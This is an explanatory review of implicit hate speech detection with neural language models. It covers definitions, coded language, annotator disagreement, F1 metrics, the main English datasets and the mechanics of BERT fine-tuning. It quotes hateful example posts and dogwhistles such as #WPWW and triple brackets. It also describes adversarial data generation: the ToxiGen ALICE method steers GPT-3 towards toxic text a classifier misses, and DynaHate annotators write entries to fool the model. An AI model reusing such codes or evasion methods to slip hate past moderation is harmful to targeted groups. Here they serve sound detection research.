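# Implicit Hate Speech Detection with Neural Language Models: Training Data and Transfer Across Topics

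## What is implicit hate speech, and how is a detector tested?

Implicit hate speech is language that indirectly disparages people for a characteristic such as race or religion. The writer uses a hint, an ironic remark, a stereotype or a code word instead of slurs and insults. Researchers have worked on detecting hate speech automatically since the early 2010s, and current software handles open abuse fairly well. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) describe detectors that still struggle with implicit hate speech.

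Hate speech has no settled definition, and the United Nations notes that international human rights law contains no universal one. As a working definition, the UN's *Understanding hate speech* describes it as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Only people can be its targets, so criticism of a state or a religious doctrine doesn't count.

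"Who they are" refers to protected characteristics, but papers differ on which ones they include. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, told their annotators (the people who label posts for a dataset) to consider ethnicity, race, national origin, religion, sex, gender and sexual orientation. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, follow Meta's policy, which includes caste, disability and severe disease. *Explain the Flag* (2026) also includes occupation, political affiliation and physical appearance. A post that insults bankers could therefore count as hate speech in one dataset but not in another. The people a hateful message disparages are called its target group.

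### Explicit, implicit and coded

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) distinguished explicit from implicit abuse in *Understanding Abuse*, and later work has adopted the distinction. They compared it to the difference in linguistics between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, what people associate with the word. Explicit hate is hateful in its literal meaning. "I hate immigrants" is a mild example.

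Implicit hate speech has a literal meaning that is harmless or at least ambiguous. ElSherief and colleagues define it as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic, and sort it into six classes. Ocampo and colleagues give the example "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?" Taken literally, this is a question about a doctrine, which the United Nations definition would exempt. Ocampo and colleagues count it as hateful because the question is rhetorical and invites a negative inference. To read it as an attack on people, an annotator must also extend that inference from the religion to its followers, and not every annotator will.

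Coded language is a special case of implicit hate speech. It uses words or phrases, called dogwhistles, that look harmless to outsiders but carry a hateful meaning for those who know the code. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners take "cosmopolitan" to mean "worldly", while a few hear "Jewish". A reader with general knowledge can often work out what a sarcastic question implies, but some codes are arbitrary and cannot be inferred from the sentence. For example, Waseem and colleagues mention forum users who replaced slurs with the names of internet companies.

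### Speaker, place and shared knowledge

Whether a sentence is hateful can depend on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted various slurs into each. Gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when assuming the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% when assuming the author was an outsider. Part of the gap comes from the instructions, since most of the criteria for harm applied only to outsiders.

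Knowing the speaker does not settle the matter either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities to label texts containing slurs against their own group. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.15 for a slur against LGBTQIA+ people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. The exact values mean little, because the study had only 21 completed sets of labels, from people recruited through AI research networks. But they suggest that asking "the community" will not always yield one right answer. Slurs at least alert a reader to the problem through their wording, a signal that implicit hate lacks.

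Labels also depend on the annotator's country. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. The majority labels of all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, though this figure may overstate how much country matters. Most annotators in every country except South Africa labelled a joke about planting trees in Harlem, a historically Black district of New York, as hateful.

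Some of this is ordinary disagreement between individuals. When Lee and colleagues drew panels at random from all five countries, the panels agreed on about 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Country therefore adds only about two points of disagreement on average. It adds more for distant pairs such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74.0% of posts, far less than random panels would by chance.

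A code depends on shared knowledge. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, insiders combine the message with a signal of who the speaker is to get the coded meaning. Outsiders get only the literal message, which the speaker can claim is all they meant if challenged. A list of forbidden words is of limited use against codes because the same words are also used innocently. "Soy" is usually a food, but *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives it as a code for someone liberal and therefore supposedly weak and effeminate.

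Implicit hate of all kinds often leaves out background needed to understand it. Ocampo and colleagues labeled 49% of their 1,238 implicit messages as lacking context and 16% as needing knowledge from outside the text. The guidelines for *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, treat references to historical or cultural events as a separate strategy of implicit hate. A model that receives only the text of a post must already have such knowledge.

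### What the model brings with it

Many detectors start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Common choices are BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, and RoBERTa, a later variant from Facebook. The basic version of BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers. In pretraining, developers hide some of the words in a very large body of ordinary, unlabeled text and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the hidden words well. The network learns grammar, word meanings and a good deal of incidental knowledge because these help it predict the words.

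Fine-tuning turns the encoder into a detector. Researchers attach a small classifier that takes the encoder's vector and outputs a label, such as "hate" or "not hate". They then run labelled posts through the combined network and adjust its weights to reduce the errors. A few passes through the data are enough; ElSherief and colleagues tried between one and four. The model will use any regularity that separates hateful from harmless posts in that collection, including those that result only from how the researchers gathered the posts.

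Further pretraining comes between these two stages. The encoder is again trained to predict hidden words, this time in unlabelled text from the domain of interest. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, cite early evidence that further pretraining on abusive text might help a detector on unfamiliar datasets. It could also help with coded language. In general text "cosmopolitan" mostly means worldly, and the encoder will represent it that way unless it is also trained on text by people who use the word as code. The model must still be fine-tuned on labelled posts afterwards to learn which uses are hateful.

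### Scoring a detector

Suppose that 100 posts out of 1,000 are hateful. A detector finds 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 60 | 840 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which here is (40 + 840) / 1,000 = 0.88. A detector that never flags anything would score higher, at 0.90.

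Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, 40 / 100 = 0.40. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, also 40 / 100 = 0.40. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector with 0.9 precision and 0.1 recall gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

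Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. For the harmless class, precision, recall and F1 are all 840 / 900, or about 0.93. Macro F1 is then (0.40 + 0.93) / 2, or about 0.67. The detector that never flags anything gets about 0.47, so macro F1 penalises it. Still, 0.67 makes a system that misses 60 out of 100 hateful posts look better than it is, so it helps to see the F1 for hate as well.

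Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The formulas give the same result in the worked example, because precision equals recall in each class, but their results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst recommend the first.

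A second problem, which matters more for comparing datasets, is that accuracy and macro F1 both depend on how common each class is, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. If the same detector, with the same 40% recall and the same rate of false alarms among harmless posts, is given 500 hateful posts and 500 harmless ones, it finds 200 hateful posts and raises about 33 false alarms. F1 for hate rises from 0.40 to 0.55, accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.67, and macro F1 falls slightly to 0.64. Real datasets do differ this much. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) brings together datasets that include one with 12% hateful posts in its training data and another with 59%.

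### Testing on the same dataset and on another

In-dataset evaluation trains and tests a model on different posts from the same dataset. ElSherief and colleagues used 60% of their data for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. Their fine-tuned BERT model separated implicit hate from harmless posts with an accuracy of 78.3% and an F1 of 68.9 (papers often multiply F1 by 100). The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other if that F1 covers only the hateful class and about 36% of the test posts are hateful.

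A model that does well on held-out posts has done more than memorise its training examples, but this does not show that it would work elsewhere. The training and held-out posts come from the same search terms and period, and the same pool of annotators labelled them under the same guidelines. Yin and Zubiaga conclude from the studies they reviewed that such tests had severely overestimated how well models generalise.

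Cross-dataset evaluation tests a model on a dataset it was not trained on. In the strict form that *xList-Hate* (2026) uses, the model gets no adaptation to the new data. This is closer to real use, and *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes strong performance on one dataset with poor transfer to others as a common failure. But a low score does not show why the model failed, because datasets usually differ in several ways. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) uses three English datasets that differ in how posts were sampled, which groups the posts target and how annotators labelled them. One covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so moving to it from either of the others changes the topic as well as the sampling and labelling.

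A test of "implicit" hate speech detection can also include explicit posts. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) tests implicit-hate detectors on three datasets, and in two of them it merges explicit, implicit and offensive posts into a single "hate" label. A good score on those two may come partly from the explicit cases, which are easier to detect.

Strictly speaking, a change of topic means that only the target group or kind of hatred changes. One way to isolate this change is to leave every post about one group out of training and then test the detector on those posts, keeping the platform, annotation guidelines and annotators the same.

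A detector may be used in a new country where people speak the same language. Lee and colleagues had annotators in different countries label the same posts, which isolates differences of judgement. A model used in a new country also has to handle unfamiliar words and events. There is some sign of this in their data, where pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from an older, largely American dataset but on only 76.2% of those collected from the other four countries.

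The effect of a change of language is the hardest to separate from the effects of other changes, because each language tends to come with its own dataset. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) equalizes the amount of training data at about 10,000 posts for each language with enough hateful examples, but the sources and periods still differ. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) pairs an English dataset with one that covers English, French and Arabic, so moving between the two English portions changes the dataset but not the language. The share of "not offensive" posts still ranged from 11.8% to 27.3% across the three languages, and the paper identifies this imbalance as the decisive variable in cross-lingual results.

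When someone applies a model trained on broad American data to racism in another English-speaking country, much of the material may be what social scientists call covert racism. The dataset, the topic and the country all change at once, so a single F1 score can't show how much each change contributed to the resulting drop in performance.

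## Which datasets do the models learn from?

Most research on implicit hate speech in English relies on four datasets: the Implicit Hate Corpus, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DynaHate) and ToxiGen. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat these four as the representative public benchmarks. All are broad-topic datasets, meaning each covers hatred of many target groups.

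Hate makes up little of what people post, which made these datasets hard to build. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts. Researchers usually search for slurs and other offensive words instead, but that mostly turns up explicit hate. Each team therefore needed another source of implicit hate, and its choice of source determined much of what a model can learn from the dataset.

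### Collecting posts from hate groups and joke forums

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups. They started from a list kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation, and took its eight largest ideological categories. Four of these cover white supremacists (the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazis, skinheads and white nationalists), three cover groups hostile to immigrants, Muslims or LGBT people, and one covers Black separatists. In each category they picked the three accounts with the most followers and downloaded everything these accounts posted between January 2015 and December 2017, about 4.7 million tweets.

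To narrow this down, they computed which nouns, adjectives and hashtags were most typical of each ideology and kept only tweets containing at least one of an ideology's top 25 terms. They then removed explicit hate by deleting tweets that an older classifier, HateSonar, flagged as offensive, along with tweets containing terms from two lists of swearwords and slurs. In the remaining tweets, extremists discuss their usual subjects without explicit language. Both the hateful and the harmless tweets come from this pool, so a model trained on the corpus learns to distinguish extremists' hateful remarks from their other remarks, with no examples of ordinary users discussing subjects such as immigration.

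Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. Three workers labelled each tweet. At least two agreed on 95.3% of tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. By majority vote, 933 tweets were explicit hate, 4,909 were implicit hate and 13,291 were not hate.

Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes, a task on which crowd workers had agreed less than 30% of the time. The assistants also rejected some of the tweets the crowd workers had chosen, judging them not hateful. This left 4,153 tweets, about 15% fewer than before.

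| Class | What it covers | Share at first | Share after expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victims of racism | 35% | 24% |
| Incitement to violence | Praises hate groups and their ideologies, or flaunts the in-group's power | 28% | 20% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime, terrorism or other bad traits; includes Holocaust denial | 25% | 18% |
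| Inferiority language | Implies that one group is worth less than another | 6% | 14% |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 3% | 13% |
| Threats and intimidation | Suggests harm to a group or the loss of its rights | 1% | 10% |
| Other | | 1% | 1% |

The last column exists because three of the classes were too small to train on. ElSherief and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, ran it over 364,300 unlabelled ones and, for each rare class, sampled 1,800 of the tweets it assigned to that class. They added posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and from a corpus of posts on Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. After the research assistants had labelled this material, there were 6,346 implicit posts. Because the expansion was meant to balance the classes, the final shares are a poor measure of how often hate groups use irony.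 The Implicit Hate Corpus may also now share some posts with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should check for overlap.

For each of the 6,346 posts, two annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement, a plain rewording of what the post suggests. One tweet reads "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange". One annotator wrote its implied statement as "black people can't survive without white people". A model can learn from such pairs that differently worded texts carry the same message. Kim and colleagues trained on this dataset and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the two of the four main datasets that include implied statements.

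Reported sizes of the Implicit Hate Corpus differ. Kim and colleagues give 19,112 tweets, while *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) and *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) give 21,480. ElSherief and colleagues, who built the corpus, report 19,112 for the crowd-labelled stage, although their three class counts add up to 19,133. They give 22,584 when they compare the corpus with others.

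The count of 21,480 probably includes the expansion. Brook and Markov describe that version as roughly 62% harmless, 33% implicit and 5% explicit. The 13,291 harmless tweets from the crowd stage are 62% of 21,480, so nearly all of the extra posts must be hateful. The expansion's 2,193 implicit posts and the crowd stage's 4,909 add up to 7,102, which is 33% of 21,480. This is an inference from the counts, and it doesn't explain the figure of 22,584. Hateful posts make up 31% of the smaller version and 38% of the larger one. F1 rises with that share, so scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

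The Social Bias Inference Corpus, by Sap and colleagues, draws on a wider range of sources. Of its 44,671 posts, 36% come from Reddit, 37% from Twitter and 27% from hate communities: Gab, the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and two subreddits that Reddit banned for inciting violence against women. The tweets, many of them explicit, come from three earlier datasets, two of which were collected by searching for slurs or for racist and sexist hashtags.

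Three Reddit forums for offensive jokes supplied 13,934 posts, or 31% of the corpus. ElSherief and colleagues object that this many jokes in a set format could inflate scores on implicit examples. A model might learn that a set-up question followed by a punchline is usually offensive, which is true on those forums but not much use for classifying posts from elsewhere.

Three crowd workers in the United States and Canada labeled each post. They judged whether it was offensive, whether its author meant it to be, whether it was lewd, and whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote down the implied stereotype. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied stereotype is that women are less qualified. The workers produced about 34,000 pairs of a group and a stereotype. Because 82% of the workers were White and only 4% were Black, many posts about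 Black people probably had no Black annotator.

The main label is offensiveness "to anyone", and workers applied it 44.8% of the time. This category is broader than hate speech because it includes insults to a single acquaintance that target no group. Later papers often omit this distinction. For example, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) lists the same 44.8% as the corpus's share of hate.

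### Writing and generating hate to order

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built DynaHate, described in *Learning from the Worst*, by hiring 20 annotators to write entries that a classifier would mislabel, rather than collecting posts. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing datasets totalling 468,928 entries. An annotator typed in an entry, saw how the model classified it and tried again with something harder. At least one other annotator checked each label. After each round, the team retrained the model on the new entries, and the annotators then wrote entries to test the improved version.

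The annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. They fooled the first model with 54.7% of their entries and the last one with 27.7%, even though they had become more skilled. In rounds two to four, half of the entries are perturbations, which annotators made by changing an existing entry just enough to flip its label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council". A model trained on both versions can't rely on the rest of the sentence to identify hate. In the last two rounds, the annotators also searched hateful sites for real material and rewrote it.

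The weakness of this method is the small number of writers. In round two, some of them used templates, inserting one group after another into the same sentence, and Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. The round-two model also performed substantially worse on entries by writers who were not in its training data, because it had partly learned the habits of particular writers. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from writers who do not appear in the training data.

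Annotators also agreed less on labels as the entries became more realistic, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.815 in round two to 0.52 in round four. The early figure was probably high partly because the entries were so artificial.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, instead of human writers to create ToxiGen. The dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, with roughly 10,000 benign and 10,000 toxic statements for each group. To get benign statements, the team gathered sentences about a group from blogs and news articles and gave GPT-3 several at a time, after which it tended to produce a similar one. For toxic statements, they used implicitly hateful sentences from hate forums and Reddit. They read the output, added the best sentences to their examples and repeated the process.

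Including equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group addresses a known fault of collected data. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a finding that over 93% of mentions of Jewish people in the Social Bias Inference Corpus are toxic. A model trained on such posts can score well by treating the word "Jewish" as a sign of hate, but it will then flag harmless posts by and about Jews.

For 14,174 of the statements, they added a procedure called ALICE, which sets GPT-3 against a toxicity classifier. GPT-3 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and ALICE scores each candidate for the next token as follows:

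score = 0.5 × log P(token, given the text so far) + 0.5 × log P(chosen class, given the text with that token added)

ALICE combines a probability from GPT-3, which keeps the sentence fluent, with the classifier's probability for a chosen class. If the prompt is toxic, the chosen class is "benign", so ALICE favours wording that the classifier scores as harmless. If the prompt is benign, the chosen class is "toxic". In a comparison on 125 prompts, the classifier misclassified 26.4% of the ALICE statements, against 16.8% of those from ordinary generation.

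Annotators never read most of the statements in ToxiGen. GPT-3 wrote the statements, and each is labelled toxic if the examples in its prompt were toxic, regardless of its content. In a sample they did read, annotators agreed with the benign label for 95.2% of statements generated without ALICE, but with the toxic label for only 67.7%. With ALICE, agreement with the toxic label fell to 40.3%. This is unsurprising, since ALICE steers toxic prompts towards text that looks harmless and sometimes produces text that is harmless.

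ALICE statements are only 5% of the dataset, so the 67.7% figure matters more. If it holds throughout the dataset, about a third of the statements labelled toxic are not clearly toxic to a human reader. This estimate comes from only 62 toxic prompts and could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. A larger check also suggests that the labels overstate toxicity, since annotators rated 30.2% of 792 statements as harmful, while half of the full dataset is labelled toxic.

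| Dataset | Built by | Text | Source of labels | Entries | Positive label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | ElSherief and colleagues | Tweets by US hate groups, 2015–2017, plus some added posts | Crowd workers, then three research assistants | 19,112 to 22,584 | 31–40% hate |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Sap and colleagues | Reddit, Twitter and hate communities | Crowd workers in the US and Canada | 44,671 | 44.8% offensive |
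| DynaHate | Vidgen and colleagues | Written by annotators, 2020–2021 | 20 trained annotators, 60% of them British | 41,255 | 54% hate |
| ToxiGen | Hartvigsen and colleagues | Generated by GPT-3 | The prompt; people checked a sample | 274,186 | 50.1% toxic |

All four datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate than a moderator would see. By comparison, only 9.1% of posts are hateful in the Gab corpus, a random sample of 27,665 posts from a network where hate is unusually common.

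### How much of the hate is implicit?

Most of the text in four of the datasets is implicit, according to figures that Hartvigsen and colleagues collected. They put the implicit share at 96.8% for the Implicit Hate Corpus, 71.5% for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 83.3% for DynaHate and 98.2% for ToxiGen. But they measured this with a word list and counted any text without a listed swearword or slur as implicit, so even an openly hateful sentence like "I hate immigrants" would count.

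From the second round of DynaHate onwards, annotators assigned each hateful entry a type. They labelled implicit or subtle abuse "animosity", which accounts for 3,439 of the 15,065 entries with a type, or 23%. About two thirds are "derogation", which Vidgen and colleagues define as explicit attacks and insults. A good score on DynaHate therefore mostly reflects detection of explicit hate, much of it worded to get past a classifier.

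The other datasets also seem less implicit on closer inspection. Ocampo and colleagues relabelled messages from seven existing datasets, counting literally hateful wording as explicit even where it contains no slur. Of 617 posts labelled as implicit hate in the Implicit Hate Corpus, they judged 317 explicit. For ToxiGen, they judged 183 of 353 hateful posts explicit. These samples may not be representative, but they suggest that about half of what a model learns as "implicit" would be explicit under a stricter definition. Some of the examples that ElSherief and colleagues give for their own classes also seem explicit by this standard. For instance, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" contains no slur but states its meaning directly.

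Ocampo and colleagues released the result as ISHate, a dataset of 29,116 messages. Their other sources were Stormfront posts, tweets about women and immigrants, YouTube comments, and two collections of hateful messages that researchers had assembled to write replies to them. Four annotators with training in linguistics tested the scheme on 100 messages from each source and reached good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.793, where 1 is perfect). Two of them then labeled the remaining messages. The 1,238 implicit messages make up 11% of the hateful ones.

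All of the harmless messages in ISHate come from three of its seven sources, while 68% of the implicitly hateful ones come from the other four. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising where a message came from. In *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023) suspect that this shortcut accounts for some of the improvement reported on the dataset.

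Implicit posts are also scarce in AbuseEval, which consists of about 14,000 tweets from an existing dataset of offensive language, relabelled for whether they are abusive and how explicitly. Masud and colleagues wrote implied statements for 798 implicit posts in AbuseEval and 404 in the Gab corpus. If those are all the implicit posts in each dataset, they make up just under 6% of AbuseEval and about 1.5% of the Gab corpus. This scarcity probably explains why other teams turned to hate groups and language models as sources of implicit posts.

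Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) argue in *Identifying implicitly abusive remarks about identity groups using a linguistically informed approach* that datasets with a lot of implicit abuse are fairly biased, and that researchers should deal with its subtypes one at a time. Their dataset covers one subtype, short negative sentences about identity groups. "Muslims contaminate our planet" is abusive, while "Muslims despise terrorism" is not. Both sentences name the same group and contain a negative verb, so the group's name and a negative tone aren't enough to tell them apart. Because the dataset is limited to such sentences, it has no jokes, rhetorical questions or code words.

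### What "broad" means in practice

A broad-topic dataset covers most targets, but not evenly. Bourgeade and colleagues grouped 6,196 implicit posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus by the targets that annotators had written down. A post can belong to more than one group, and some belong to none.

| Target | Implicit posts |
| --- | --- |
| Black people | 1,391 |
| Immigrants or refugees | 1,386 |
| Unspecified minorities | 1,147 |
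| Muslims | 801 |
| Beliefs or religion | 652 |
| Nationality | 203 |
| LGBTQIA people | 87 |
| Gender | 58 |

In the Implicit Hate Corpus, Black people and immigrants each account for 22% of the posts. Gender accounts for less than 1%, so a model trained on this corpus alone has almost nothing from which to learn implicit misogyny. Only 87 posts are about LGBTQIA people, even though anti-LGBT groups were one of the eight categories chosen for the corpus. DynaHate covers its targets more evenly because its annotators were given a list of groups to write about. Black people are still the most frequent target, with 2,278 entries, but women are close behind with 2,192.

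The corpus contains racism as American extremists expressed it, which may limit its usefulness even for race, the topic where these numbers suggest a broad dataset should help most. One tweet asks Black people in Chicago to stop killing one another "before it becomes Detroit", which makes sense only to someone who knows the reputation of both cities. The coded symbols a model can learn from the corpus also belong to one movement. When ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful posts that their best model had missed, 15 contained such symbols, including the hashtag #WPWW ("white pride world wide") and the triple brackets that antisemites put around a word to mark it as Jewish.

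ToxiGen has a similar slant. Hartvigsen and colleagues chose its 13 groups from what they call a US perspective: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. Roma, Pakistanis and Aboriginal Australians have no separate category. DynaHate's list of priority groups includes Pakistanis, Polish people, Travellers and Aboriginal people, but none of these is among its ten most frequent targets. The tenth, Arabs, has only 410 entries.

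### Ordinary users, conversations and newer codes

Most racism that a moderator sees comes from people who belong to no hate group, and the main datasets contain little of it. *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (Nario, Lees and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to covering such racism with CovertToxicity, a dataset of about 50,000 reader comments. A commenting plugin collected them from independent news sites until it closed at the end of 2017. The researchers selected comments that earlier raters had marked as attacks on an identity group but that no more than 40% of raters had called toxic. The comments also had low toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's moderation tool.

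New raters then judged whether each comment was overtly offensive, covertly offensive or not offensive. They could also say what made a comment covertly offensive: a microaggression (a subtle slight against a group), obfuscation, emojis, humour or sarcasm, or a masked threat. Humour was the most common answer, at 33.2%.

Raters chose "covertly offensive" in 38.1% of some 316,000 individual ratings, about six per comment. Because they often disagreed, this is not the share of comments that are covertly toxic. They also found the task hard. In an early trial, 43% of them failed to mark "Peter is an idiot" as overtly offensive, and the figure fell to 5% once the instructions made them think of examples first.

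A BERT model that Nario and colleagues fine-tuned on the data barely beat chance at identifying comments that most raters considered covertly offensive, with an AUC of 0.59 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The dataset also covers toxicity, meaning anything likely to drive people out of a conversation, so it is only partly about hate speech. The comments come from ordinary users, but the labels are too noisy for the dataset to replace the others.

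Brook and Markov note that labelled datasets generally consist of isolated posts, without the conversations around them. Bourgeade and colleagues found a tweet in the Implicit Hate Corpus about oiling deer rifles to keep the "vermin" population down, which an annotator had interpreted as saying that immigrants should be shot like rats. The tweet's author may well have meant that, but the tweet doesn't mention immigrants.

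Missing context can also change the labels. Brook and Markov describe an experiment by Menini and colleagues, who had annotators relabel an existing dataset with the surrounding conversation in view. The share of posts labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. That experiment concerned abuse in general. For implicit hate, context could either lower or raise the share, since a conversation can also reveal an insult that isn't apparent from the post alone.

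The datasets are also ageing. The tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus end in 2017, and Sap and colleagues published their corpus in 2019. Ocampo and colleagues date the text used to train ToxiGen's language model to between 2016 and 2019. DynaHate's annotators stopped writing entries in January 2021. None of the four contains code words that came into use after that date, and models trained on them will recognise such words only if they appeared in the models' pretraining text.

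Researchers were still using this material in October 2025, when Brook and Markov chose the Implicit Hate Corpus as their only text dataset. Some newer datasets cover more than American English. *ParsHate* has a category for historical and cultural references, which people unfamiliar with a country's racism often fail to understand. None of the six classes in the Implicit Hate Corpus matches that category.

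## How does a neural model learn to detect implicit hate?

During fine-tuning, an encoder converts a post into a vector and computes a probability of hate from it. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to bring that probability closer to the annotators' label. The tweet "infrastructure is the white man's game", from the Implicit Hate Corpus, contains no hateful words, and the best binary classifier that ElSherief and colleagues trained in 2021 misclassified it as harmless.

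### From words to a vector

The software first splits the post into tokens. BERT's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 tokens, mostly common words and word fragments, so the software breaks a rare string such as the hashtag #WPWW into pieces that mean little on their own. The example has eight tokens, since the apostrophe and the "s" of "man's" are separate tokens. BERT adds a marker at each end, for a total of ten.

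Every token starts with a vector of 768 numbers from a lookup table. At this stage "white" has the same vector in every post, apart from some information about its position. Twelve layers of computation then bring in the context. In each layer, the network derives three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

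weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

new vector for i = Σ_j weight(i, j) × v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose q · k / √d is 2 between "game" and "white", and 0 between "game" and each of the nine other tokens. Then "white" gets a weight of e² / (e² + 9), or 0.45, and each of the others gets 0.06. Nearly half of the new vector for "game" comes from "white". Each layer of BERT does this twelve times in parallel, with different queries, keys and values, then combines the results and processes them further. The last layer outputs a contextual vector for each token.

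The classifier needs a single vector for the whole post. Most BERT detectors use the contextual vector of the opening marker. The marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector contains information from all the other tokens.

Implicit hate might need more of these layers than explicit hate. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) tested this in *HatePrototypes*. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of 500 hateful training posts and of 500 harmless ones, then assigned each new post to the more similar average. Processing could stop at the first layer where a post's similarities to the two averages clearly differed. They conclude that implicit posts need more layers, but their figures are mixed. With BERT, posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus took 10.5 layers on average, against 9.8 for one explicit dataset and 10.7 for the other. More clearly, the first layer was inadequate for all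 four datasets they tried. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, macro F1 was 52 with first-layer vectors and 74 with last-layer vectors.

### From the vector to a probability

The classifier multiplies each entry of the post's vector h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the vector has three entries instead of 768, with the invented values h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), w = (0.2, 0.4, −0.5) and b = 0. Then z = 0.2 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −1.0, and p is about 0.27. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector labels the post harmless.

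Lowering the threshold for flagging a post catches more hate but raises more false alarms. Two detectors can balance the two differently and still get similar scores. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) show this in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* with BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it found 82% of the hateful posts (recall), and 61% of the posts it flagged were hateful (precision). When they added features for emotion and background knowledge, recall fell to 62% and precision rose to 71%. The second detector missed about twice as many hateful posts, but macro F1 fell only from 77.1 to 76.8.

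### Learning from the error

During training, the label y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the probability is from the label:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For the example, y = 1 and L = −log 0.27 = 1.31. The loss is only 0.01 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.99) but rises to 4.6 for a confident mistake (p = 0.01).

Calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss. For the classifier's weights the rule is simple:

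new w = w − η (p − y) h

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The constant b follows the same rule without the h. With η = 0.1, one update changes the example as follows:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights w | (0.20, 0.40, −0.50) | (0.27, 0.36, −0.35) |
| Constant b | 0 | 0.07 |
| Score z | −1.00 | −0.54 |
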